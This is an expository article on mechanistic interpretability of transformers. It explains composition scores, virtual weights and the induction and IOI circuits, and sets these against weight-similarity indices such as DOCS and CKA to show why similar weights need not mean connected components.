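# Coherence heat maps and clustering of transformer weights, and what they show about how components interact

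## How transformer components write to and read from one another

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a score for every token that could come next. Training determines the model's weights, which are the numbers in its matrices. When the model processes a text, it uses these fixed weights to compute other numbers, called activations, which vary with the text.

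Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computation a trained network performs, often want to know which components of a transformer work together. These components may be attention heads, single neurons, whole layers, or the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. One approach is to score every pair of components for how well their weights or activations line up, draw the scores as a coloured grid called a heat map, and sort the components into clusters. Such scores are loosely called "coherence", but the word has no agreed definition, and two studies that use it may have computed different things. How to interpret any of these scores depends on how the components connect.

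### The residual stream

At each token position, a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding plus, in models such as GPT-2, a vector that encodes the position. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads, which work in parallel, and then the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, the scores for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature uses for testing, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and each head works internally with vectors of 64 numbers.

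Components only ever add to the stream, so its content at any layer is an exact sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token, $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added at that position, and the sum runs over all components before the layer in question.

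A component that takes input from the stream first multiplies it by its own matrix $R$. Multiplication distributes over addition, so $Rx_i$ splits into $R\,\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$, $R\,\mathrm{pos}(i)$ and one term $R\Delta_c(i)$ for each earlier component. The layers in between add terms but don't change the existing ones, so a head in layer 11 can read the output of a head in layer 0 as directly as that of a head in layer 10. The earlier component is the writer and the later one is the reader. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so they cannot form such a pair. This leaves 9,504 writer–reader pairs of heads in GPT-2 small.

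Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream on these grounds as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. They also pointed out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. The 768 individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and a sensible comparison of two components has to use directions and subspaces. RowanWang (2022), in *Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability*, describes both the channel view and another, in which the stream holds a draft of the prediction that each layer refines. The two views are compatible because the unembedding, which turns the stream into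 the prediction, is the last component to read from it.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (3,072 neurons and 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small). All the MLP layers write to the same stream, so many neurons must write in overlapping directions.

### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Its query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each reduce a stream vector from 768 numbers to 64, and its output matrix $W_O$ expands 64 numbers back to 768. At position $i$ the head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ and takes its dot product with the key $W_K x_j$ of every position $j$ up to and including $i$. After scaling, a softmax turns these dot products into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then averages the values $W_V x_j$ with those weights, multiplies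 the result by $W_O$ and adds it to the stream at position $i$.

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. The score between two positions is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, and the output is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. Hence the two combined matrices that nearly all later work uses:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

A head's QK matrix governs where it moves information from, and its OV matrix governs what information it moves (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). Once the attention weights are given, the head applies a fixed linear map to the residual stream.

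Both combined matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because everything passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers. A head can therefore only read from and write to a small subspace of the stream, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes of the OV matrix. The geometry is worth studying because two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap. If every head read and wrote in all directions, we could learn little from its weights about which components it interacts with.

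Some papers write stream vectors as rows instead of columns, which reverses the order of every product. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the OV matrix as $W_V W_O$ instead of $W_O W_V$, but it is the same object. In many newer models, heads also share some of their weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of key and value matrices, so four heads share each set and will look alike on some maps for that reason alone.

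### Virtual weights and the three kinds of composition

Suppose one component adds $Wa$ to the stream, where $W$ is its output matrix and $a$ its internal activity. A second component with input matrix $R$ receives $RWa$ from it. The product $RW$ behaves like a set of weights connecting the two components directly, although the model's files don't contain this matrix. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Virtual weights describe how much of the first component's output the second would read, ignoring interference from everything else in the stream.

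The simplest case is a neuron $m$, which has one read direction $r_m$ and one write direction $w_m$. It computes $r_m^\top x$, applies a non-linear function $g$, and adds $g(r_m^\top x)\,w_m$ to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the read direction as a pattern detector and the write direction as the value it releases. The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction.

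A head has three inputs, so one head can feed another in three ways. With $w$ for the writer and $r$ for the reader:

- Q-composition, in which the writer's output enters the reader's query, has virtual weights $W_{QK,r}^\top W_{OV,w}$.
- K-composition, in which it enters the reader's key, has $W_{QK,r} W_{OV,w}$.
- V-composition, in which it enters the reader's value, has $W_{OV,r} W_{OV,w}$.

The two formulas containing QK come from expanding the attention score. The stream at each position is the sum of the writer's contribution and the rest, $x_i = \bar{x}_i + W_{OV,w}u_i$, where $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of what the writer read. Substituting this into $x_i^\top W_{QK,r}\,x_j$ produces four terms. The first does not involve the writer, the second has the writer only on the key side (K-composition), the third has it only on the query side (Q-composition), and the fourth has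 it on both sides. Wang proves that the fourth term vanishes whenever either one-sided link does, so a map does not need to show it separately.

Q- and K-composition change where the reading head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves from there. Two heads linked by V-composition act much like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call a "virtual attention head."

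### Measuring the size of a matrix

Virtual weights between two heads in GPT-2 small fill a grid of 768 by 768 numbers, so a heat map needs some way to boil them down to one. The usual tools are singular values and the Frobenius norm, and a small matrix is enough to show both:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$M$ maps $(0,1)$ to $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Every other input is a weighted sum of these two, so $M$ triples the part of any input along the second axis and moves it to the first, and moves the part along the first axis to the second without changing its length. Singular value decomposition describes any matrix in this way, using perpendicular input directions, perpendicular output directions, and the amount of stretch for each matched pair. The directions are called singular directions, and the stretches, here 3 and 1, are called singular values. The rank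 is the number of nonzero singular values.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. It always equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it measures total strength across all directions.

Now let $M$ be a writer. A neuron with read direction $(1,0)$ has virtual weights $(0,3)$ with it, of norm 3. A neuron with read direction $(0,1)$ has virtual weights $(1,0)$, of norm 1, which would be zero if the 1 in $M$ were a 0. The norm of the product thus depends on whether the reader's input directions match the writer's output directions and on how strongly each component uses them. The best-known connection score, the composition score, is this norm divided by the product of the two matrices' norms. A head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 matched pairs of directions instead of two, though Wang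 reports that often far fewer contribute substantially.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation complicates this picture. GPT-2 applies it before each component reads the stream, to keep the numbers in a workable range during training. It subtracts the mean of the 768 entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Many later models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction.

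Most of this is the same for every input. Subtracting the average is a fixed linear map, and so is multiplying by the gains, so researchers usually fold both into the reading matrix that follows. With $\gamma$ for the gains, $d$ for the stream's width and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, the folded matrix is

$$\widetilde{W} = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

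The learned offset becomes a constant that no longer depends on the stream. The division by $\sigma(x)$, one number per position that varies with the text, cannot be folded in. This matters little for a fixed reader, since the division scales all incoming writes equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Comparisons between paths that run through different layers are less reliable. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this kind of preprocessing substantially changed composition scores in GPT-2 small, so scores from raw weights and scores from processed weights are not directly comparable.

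### Two circuits that serve as test cases

Researchers mostly test scores computed from weights by comparing them with two circuits. A circuit is a small group of components that together produce a known behaviour.

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises that token's logit. The head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the positions of B and the second A initially share no information. At B's position, the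 previous-token head attends one step back and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was A. Through K-composition, the induction head's key at B's position includes this information and matches its query at the second A. Its OV matrix then copies B forward.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second route, Q-composition, in which a duplicate-token head finds the earlier A and passes its position to the induction head's query. The two-layer model in which Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads was also more complicated than they had thought. In 2023 they corrected a software error in their composition diagram, and the new diagram showed two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

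The other, larger test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this task to 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 4.11 means head 11 of layer 4, counting both from zero; other papers write L4H11.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
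|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the first "John" to the position of "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
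| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The circuit is useful for testing scores because it contains all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads, duplicate-token and induction heads feed the values of S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads feed the queries of name movers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still describes it as one of the best-known examples of circuit analysis.

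Evidence for circuits like these comes largely from ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and recording what changes. Wang and colleagues found that the crude form, setting the output to zero, gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on an average level of input. They instead replaced each output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name appears at a given position but not which name it is. When they ablated everything outside the 26 heads this way, the attention circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as the difference between their logits. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies the same technique to induction, using averages from prompts without repetition.

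However, a small ablation effect does not prove that a component was unused. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so their list of 26 heads is incomplete, and a weight-based score that points to a head outside it is not necessarily wrong.

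Olsson and colleagues judged their evidence on induction heads to be strong and causal in small models but mostly correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since extended the causal evidence somewhat. Zeroing the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences and greatly worsened the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

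### What the weights might show in advance

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by starting from a behaviour and working back to the heads responsible. Li and colleagues argue that this approach cannot show what the heads look like as a population before anyone has picked a task. The weights can be studied without picking one. Elhage and colleagues first looked at the induction heads in their two-layer model because their weights showed more K-composition than expected by chance, and worked out afterwards what the heads do. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between heads, three for each of its 9,504 pairs, and the virtual weights for each link can be computed without running the model. How much can those weights reveal about which components interact?

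## What coherence means, and why similar weights are not connected weights

The meaning of a coherence heat map depends first on what its scores compare. "Coherence" has exact definitions in signal processing, but most heat maps of transformer weights use none of them.

### Meanings of coherence

Mutual coherence is a property of a single matrix. To find it, take the columns $a_1, \dots, a_N$, compute the cosine of the angle between every two of them, and keep the largest absolute value:

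$$\mu(A) = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|a_i^\top a_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a_j\|}.$$

Mutual coherence is 0 when all columns are at right angles and 1 when two of them lie along the same line. The measure comes from sparse approximation, which approximates a signal using a few columns of a large matrix and works badly if two columns are nearly the same. *Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) describes mutual coherence as the largest off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, the grid of cosines between all pairs of columns. In a heat map of the absolute values in that grid, the brightest cell off the diagonal would show the mutual coherence.

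A matrix with more columns ($N$) than dimensions ($M$) cannot have zero mutual coherence, because its columns cannot all be perpendicular to each other. *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (2017) gives the lower limit as $\sqrt{(N-M)/(M(N-1))}$. The 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small write to a shared stream of 768 dimensions, so the limit for their write directions is about 0.03.

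Spectral coherence compares two signals that vary over time. Euan, Sun and Ombao (2017), in *Coherence-based Time Series Clustering for Brain Connectivity Visualization*, define it at frequency $\omega$ as

$$\kappa_{jk}(\omega) = \frac{|f_{jk}(\omega)|^2}{f_{jj}(\omega)\,f_{kk}(\omega)},$$

where $f_{jj}$ and $f_{kk}$ measure how strongly each signal varies at that frequency and $f_{jk}$ measures how far they vary together. They extended this measure from pairs of signals to groups, and used hierarchical clustering to group electrodes that had recorded a patient's brain activity before and during an epileptic seizure. They interpret the clusters as connected brain regions.

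Earlier methods grouped signals with similar spectra, meaning signals that are strong at the same frequencies. Euan and colleagues point out that two independent signals can have identical spectra and zero correlation. Two components of a transformer can likewise have similar weights without exchanging anything.

Weights have no time axis, so spectral coherence does not apply to them directly. Token positions do form a sequence, and *Multiscale POD of Transformer Attention Fields* (Zeris, 2026) applies a related measure to them. Zeris averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer, splits the result into patterns of different lengths, and computes a "cross-coherency" for each pair of positions. The cross-coherency has magnitude 1 when the offset between the two positions' patterns is the same in every document. A map of these values compares positions in a text, while a map of layers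 or heads compares parts of the model, even if both have "coherence" in their titles.

In its loosest use, "coherence" means any pairwise alignment of weights or activations. "Coherent" can also simply describe how a map looks, as when *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the middle layers of a model as forming a "coherent block". A reader of a "coherence map" therefore has to look up which formula and which matrices were used to make it.

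### Similarity and connection

A similarity map shows whether two components' weights resemble each other, while a connection map shows whether a later component reads from the directions an earlier one writes to. It is easy to construct heads for which the two maps give opposite results.

Suppose a residual stream has only three axes, and each head writes to one axis and reads one axis with its query, key and value. In the first pair, both heads read axis 1 and write to axis 2. Their weights are identical, yet the later head reads nothing from the earlier one, because it does not read axis 2. In the second pair, the earlier head reads axis 1 and writes to axis 2, while the later head reads axis 2 and writes to axis 3. Their read directions are perpendicular and so are their write directions, but the later head reads exactly what the earlier one writes.

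| Earlier head | Later head | Cosine between read directions | Cosine between write directions | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 1, writes 2 | Reads 1, writes 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads 1, writes 2 | Reads 2, writes 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The products of the OV matrices confirm this. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be unit vectors along the axes. The first pair gives $(e_2e_1^\top)(e_2e_1^\top) = 0$, since $e_1^\top e_2 = 0$. The second gives $(e_3e_2^\top)(e_2e_1^\top) = e_3e_1^\top$, a path from axis 1 to axis 3. Similar heads can also be connected. For example, two copies of a head that reads and writes axis 1 would score 1 in every column. So we can't infer the connection score from a similarity score.

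The identical heads in the first row may be redundant. If no other head changes axis 1 between them, both add much the same thing to the stream, so removing one might do little harm. But no information passes from one to the other.

Trained models contain similar heads that cannot be connected. In Llama-3.1-8B, where groups of four heads in a layer share key and value matrices, Li and colleagues listed each head's connection scores with the heads of an earlier layer and compared the lists. Within a group, the lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.997 for links into the key and 0.995 for links into the value, which the shared matrices almost guarantee. For links into the query, where each head has its own matrix, the average was 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between them. The heads in a group draw on nearly the same earlier heads, but none can take another's output as input, because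 they run in parallel.

*Flag Varieties* (2026) reports a similar pattern among query matrices. It measures the overlap between the query subspaces of a layer's heads, from 0 if they are all perpendicular to 1 if they coincide. The overlap was markedly higher in trained transformers than for random subspaces. In the paper's simplified model, weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) can favour redundant heads, which may explain the overlap. These matrices are all readers in the same layer, so a heat map of their overlap contains no links.

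The same formula can produce a similarity map or a connection map, depending on which weights it compares. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the projection kernel to measure the overlap of two subspaces. It gives a similarity score when applied to two heads' query weights and a connection score when applied to an earlier head's output weights and a later head's query weights, but they call both scores "similarity". A plain cosine likewise measures similarity when applied to two neurons' read directions and connection when applied to one neuron's write direction and a later neuron's read direction.

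### DOCS, an index of weight similarity

The leading index made specifically for comparing the weights of a language model's layers is DOCS, short for Distribution of Cosine Similarity. Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It compares two matrices $X$ and $Y$ of the same shape, such as the value matrices of two layers, in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$.
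2. For each column of $X$, keep the largest absolute cosine with any column of $Y$. Do the same for each column of $Y$.
3. Fit a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for maxima, to each of the two lists, and note where the curve peaks.
4. Average the two peaks.

The result lies between 0 and 1. Min and Wang first transpose some of the matrices so that every column is a direction in the residual stream. Columns of the query, key, value and MLP input matrices are read directions, and columns of the attention and MLP output matrices are write directions. A high score means that most directions in one layer have a close match in the other. The order of the columns doesn't matter, so a neuron in layer 8 can match any neuron in layer 9. Keeping only the best match was essential, because when they averaged all the cosines instead, the many weak ones outweighed the few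 strong ones and the map of Llama-3.1-8B lost its clear pattern.

The main argument for a new index concerns orthogonal matrices, which are square matrices whose columns all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Older indices give any two of them the same score. One such index is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F},$$

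where $\mathrm{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA thus depends on $X$ only through $XX^\top$ and on $Y$ only through $YY^\top$. If $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal matrices with $n$ columns, both products are the identity, which has trace $n$ and Frobenius norm $\sqrt{n}$. CKA is then $n/(\sqrt{n}\sqrt{n}) = 1$, whatever the two matrices are.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the columns of $X$ be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let $Y$ be $X$ rotated by 45 degrees. Each column's closest match then has a cosine of 0.71, the lowest possible for any rotation. DOCS is also 0.71, but CKA is 1, as it would be if $Y$ were a copy of $X$.

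Min and Wang found that the query and output matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are close to orthogonal. Most CKA scores between the model's MLP input matrices fell between 0.78 and 0.80, which they attributed to the same weakness. Each of these matrices has 14,336 columns in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the columns cannot all be orthogonal, but they spread almost evenly over the stream, and $XX^\top$ is again close to a multiple of the identity. Two matrices of this shape filled with independent random numbers would score about $14{,}336/(14{,}336+4{,}096) \approx 0.78$, so most scores in the CKA map are barely above what unrelated weights would produce.

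Further tests favour DOCS. Min and Wang measured how similar the base version of Llama-3.1-8B is to its instruction-tuned version and to a copy with random weights. The ratio of the first similarity to the second was about ten times higher for DOCS than for the other indices they tried. This is good evidence, since the tuned model is known to derive from the base model. DOCS also had the highest Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the scores in a map are distributed, at 0.0745 against 0.0488 for linear CKA. This is weaker evidence, because a more uneven map is not necessarily more accurate.

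Sensitivity to individual columns is a drawback when comparing attention heads, because DOCS can be low even when two matrices' columns span the same subspace. Min and Wang construct such a pair to prove that DOCS can separate matrices with perpendicular columns. The two matrices differ greatly, have $m$ columns each, and have a DOCS of $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 64 columns, DOCS would be 0.125, while the projection kernel would take its maximum value.

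Which result is right depends on the component. An MLP neuron applies its non-linear function to one particular direction, so individual columns matter. A head's value matrix has no preferred columns, because rotating the 64 numbers inside the head and undoing the rotation in its output matrix leaves the head's behavior exactly the same. Two layers could therefore contain heads that do the same thing and still have a low DOCS score for their value matrices, so DOCS is more reliable for MLP layers.

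### What the DOCS maps show

Most of the maps are brightest near the diagonal. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, neighbouring layers had the most similar key, query and MLP output matrices, and similarity fell as the distance between layers grew. But the first and last layers were somewhat more alike than expected for their distance. Min and Wang suspect this is because both work closely with the token embeddings.

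The maps of value matrices also contain brighter squares, each covering several consecutive layers. Four models had one such cluster at middle depth and another in the last layers:

| Model | Centre of the middle cluster | Start of the late cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | Around layer 19 | After layer 27 |
| Gemma-2-27b | Around layer 19 | After layer 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Around layer 10 | After layer 21 |
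| Mixtral-8x7B | Around layer 10 | After layer 23 |

The middle cluster was more distinct than the late one, which was faint in some models. Llama-3.1-70B had more than two clusters. In the map for the MLP input matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layers 7 to 12 formed a group with scores about twice as high as elsewhere.

Min and Wang found the clusters by eye and by averaging the scores in square blocks of three to seven layers along the diagonal. This procedure only finds runs of neighbouring layers, so it would miss a group such as layers 3, 15 and 28.

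They infer from these patterns that training sorts layers into distinct functional groups, and that the two clusters may be a universal feature of large language models. The first inference is plausible, since layers with matching read or write directions could well do similar work. But the evidence shows only that the weights are similar. Removing layers from a cluster, or testing what those layers contribute to a task, would show whether they share a function. Universality is a strong claim, given that the number and clarity of the clusters vary among a handful of models.

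A bright square in the published maps means only that the layers in it have similar weights. The maps cannot show which layers pass information to which, because Min and Wang compare matrices of the same type, such as the value matrices of layers 8 and 12, and never compare a matrix that writes to the residual stream with one that reads from it. DOCS is also symmetric, $S(X,Y) = S(Y,X)$, whereas information in the stream only travels from earlier layers to later ones. The formula could still be used to map connections if $X$ were the columns of an earlier layer's MLP output matrix and $Y$ the read directions of a later layer's neurons. A high score would then mean that many neurons had a matching partner.

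### Clustering by singular values

A cruder way to compare matrices is to look only at the strengths of their directions, called singular values, and ignore the directions themselves. In *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the 16 largest singular values of each of the 112 weight matrices in Llama-3.2-1B's layers (seven matrices in each of 16 layers). They normalised these lists and grouped them with k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by their distance from each group's average.

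When the matrices were split into two groups, one contained all the query and key matrices, and the other contained all the value matrices and most of the attention output, MLP up-projection and MLP down-projection matrices. Keeping 64 singular values instead of 16 changed little. The clusters mostly reflect the type of matrix, which was already known, and give little information about which layers belong together. Models from the same family produced nearly identical results, and Ye and colleagues propose using these results to identify where a model comes from.

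Singular values cannot show whether weights are connected. The earlier example matrix $M$ stretches one input direction by 3 and another by 1, and so does a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Clustering by singular values would treat the two matrices as identical, although they map the same input to different outputs.

### Maps of how layers behave

Other heat maps compare the activations that layers produce when the model processes text, instead of the weights. They often use CKA too. Each row of $X$ is then one text's vector at a given layer, minus the average vector over all texts, and $XX^\top$ measures how similar the layer's vectors for different texts are. Two layers have a high CKA if texts that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

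Fu and colleagues used a variant of CKA that also detects non-linear similarities. Their map showed three blocks of consecutive layers, which they call the feature extraction, compression and specialisation phases. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, also found three blocks in CKA maps of thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, the blocks are not always separate groups. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layers on either side of the large middle block (0–2 and 19–27) were similar enough to form a single community.

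Their main finding is that non-adjacent pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 outnumber adjacent ones by 3.6 to 15.9 times. This is largely because most pairs are non-adjacent. A model with 36 layers has 35 adjacent pairs and 595 non-adjacent ones, so the ratio would be 17 if every pair were similar. Adjacent layers are still much more likely to be similar. In Qwen3-4B, which has the lowest ratio, 32 of the 35 adjacent pairs passed the threshold (91%), but only 114 of the 595 others did (19%). The similarities between distant layers are nonetheless real and have a practical use. Usama and Jung halved the depth of each model by keeping one layer from each group of similar layers, then did some retraining. On twelve of the thirteen models, the result predicted text better than a model shortened by a standard method that scores layers one by one.

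Such a map is not evidence about weights. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream usually looks similar before and after a layer, even if that layer's weights resemble no other layer's. Min and Wang point out that the additions also tend to look similar, because successive layers receive similar inputs. Comparing only what each layer adds therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

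The residual connection also makes high similarity a weak sign that a layer is idle. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between the stream vectors of successive late layers, such as layers 23 to 28, and classifies those layers as idle because they seem to add little new information. But if a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long, everything it adds is new, and the cosine between its input and output is still $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.96$. A later component that reads that direction could depend heavily on the added vector.

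Weights can also show a pattern that activations do not. In 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, DOCS showed that the MLP input weights of layer 9 closely match those of layer 25, those of layer 10 match those of layer 26, and so on. Min and Wang conclude that the model contains a repeated stretch of layers, possibly from a training method meant to save money. They also computed CKA maps of the same layers' activations for several input texts, but these were fairly uniform and did not show the repetition. The matching weights are evidence of how the model was built, but they do not show whether layer 25 reads anything that layer 9 writes.

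## Measuring the connection between a writer and a reader

The two main connection scores for attention heads are the composition score and the projection kernel. The composition score depends on how strongly each component uses its directions, while the projection kernel depends only on which directions the components use. This makes little difference for most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but it does change which pairs score highest, and those are the ones researchers go on to investigate.

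### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues defined the composition score to measure how much of a first-layer head's output a second-layer head reads. They took the Frobenius norm of the virtual weights, which for a key link are $W_{QK,r}W_{OV,w}$, and divided it by the norms of the two matrices in that product. Doubling every weight in one of the matrices therefore leaves the score unchanged. In their diagram, they also subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, since some overlap arises by chance.

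Wang extends the formula to everything that writes to or reads from the residual stream. For a writer with matrix $W$ and a reader with matrix $R$,

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

| Component | $W$, as a writer | $R$, as a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | $W_{OV}$ | $W_{QK}^\top$ for query links, $W_{QK}$ for key links, $W_{OV}$ for value links |
| MLP neuron | Write direction $w_m$ | Read direction $r_m^\top$ |
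| Token or position embedding | Embedding matrix | None |
| Unembedding | None | Unembedding matrix |

Wang calls $C$ the coupling coefficient, but for two heads it equals the composition score. The formula covers 18 types of connection and about 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small, nearly all of them pairs of neurons.

For a key link, the reader's matrix is $W_{QK}$ rather than $W_K$ alone, because keys affect attention only through their dot products with queries. A key direction that no query matches has no effect on attention. Such a direction has a singular value near zero in $W_{QK}$ and adds almost nothing to the score, whereas a score based on $W_K$ alone would include it in full.

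The composition score has no sign because the Frobenius norm squares every entry, so a link that raises a later head's attention to a token can score the same as one that lowers it. Elhage and colleagues therefore checked separately what K-composition did in their induction heads. They found that the combined matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as one would expect if matching tokens raise the attention score.

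### Gains and angles

Singular value decomposition makes it clear what the score responds to. Let $v_k$ be the reader's input directions and $a_\ell$ the writer's output directions, with singular values $\sigma_k$ and $s_\ell$. Wang calls these singular values gains, because each is the factor by which a component strengthens or weakens a signal along one direction. If $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between $v_k$ and $a_\ell$, the product $RW$ is a table with entries $\sigma_k s_\ell \cos\theta_{k\ell}$, rotated on both sides. Rotations leave the Frobenius norm unchanged, so $\|RW\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all these entries. Dividing it by the squared norms of the two matrices, $\sum_k \sigma_k^2$ for the reader and $\sum_\ell s_\ell^2$ for the writer, gives

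$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k'}\sigma_{k'}^2}, \qquad q_\ell = \frac{s_\ell^2}{\sum_{\ell'} s_{\ell'}^2}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared gain that falls on its direction $k$, and $q_\ell$ is the corresponding share for the writer's direction $\ell$. Each set of shares adds up to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high only if the directions the writer uses most line up with those the reader uses most.

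A pair of neurons has only one direction on each side, so $p = q = 1$, the sum has a single term, and $C = |\cos\theta|$.

$C$ is 0 exactly when the reader's input directions are all perpendicular to the writer's output directions. It reaches 1 only if each component uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. Heads use many directions, so they cannot get near 1. If a writer and a reader share the same 64 directions and use them all equally, each of the 64 matching pairs contributes $(1/64)^2$, so $C^2 = 1/64$ and $C = 0.125$. Two neurons with that score are nearly perpendicular, but two heads with it may overlap completely. Wang describes heads and neurons as being on a common scale, which is true of the chance level but not of the highest possible score.

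### Computing the score without the full matrices

Multiplying two 768-by-768 matrices takes about 450 million multiplications, and a map of the heads in GPT-2 small needs 28,512 such products. Wang avoids forming these products by using the standard trace identity $\mathrm{tr}(ABC) = \mathrm{tr}(CAB)$, which allows a matrix to be moved from one end of a product to the other.

The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix $M$ is $\mathrm{tr}(M^\top M)$. For a key link, $M = W_{Q,r}^\top W_{K,r} W_{O,w} W_{V,w}$. The two matrices in the middle multiply to $X = W_{K,r}W_{O,w}$, which is only 64 by 64. Substituting and moving $W_{V,w}^\top$ from the front of the product to the back gives

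$$\|W_{QK,r}W_{OV,w}\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(X^\top g_Q\, X\, g_V\right), \qquad g_Q = W_{Q,r}W_{Q,r}^\top, \quad g_V = W_{V,w}W_{V,w}^\top.$$

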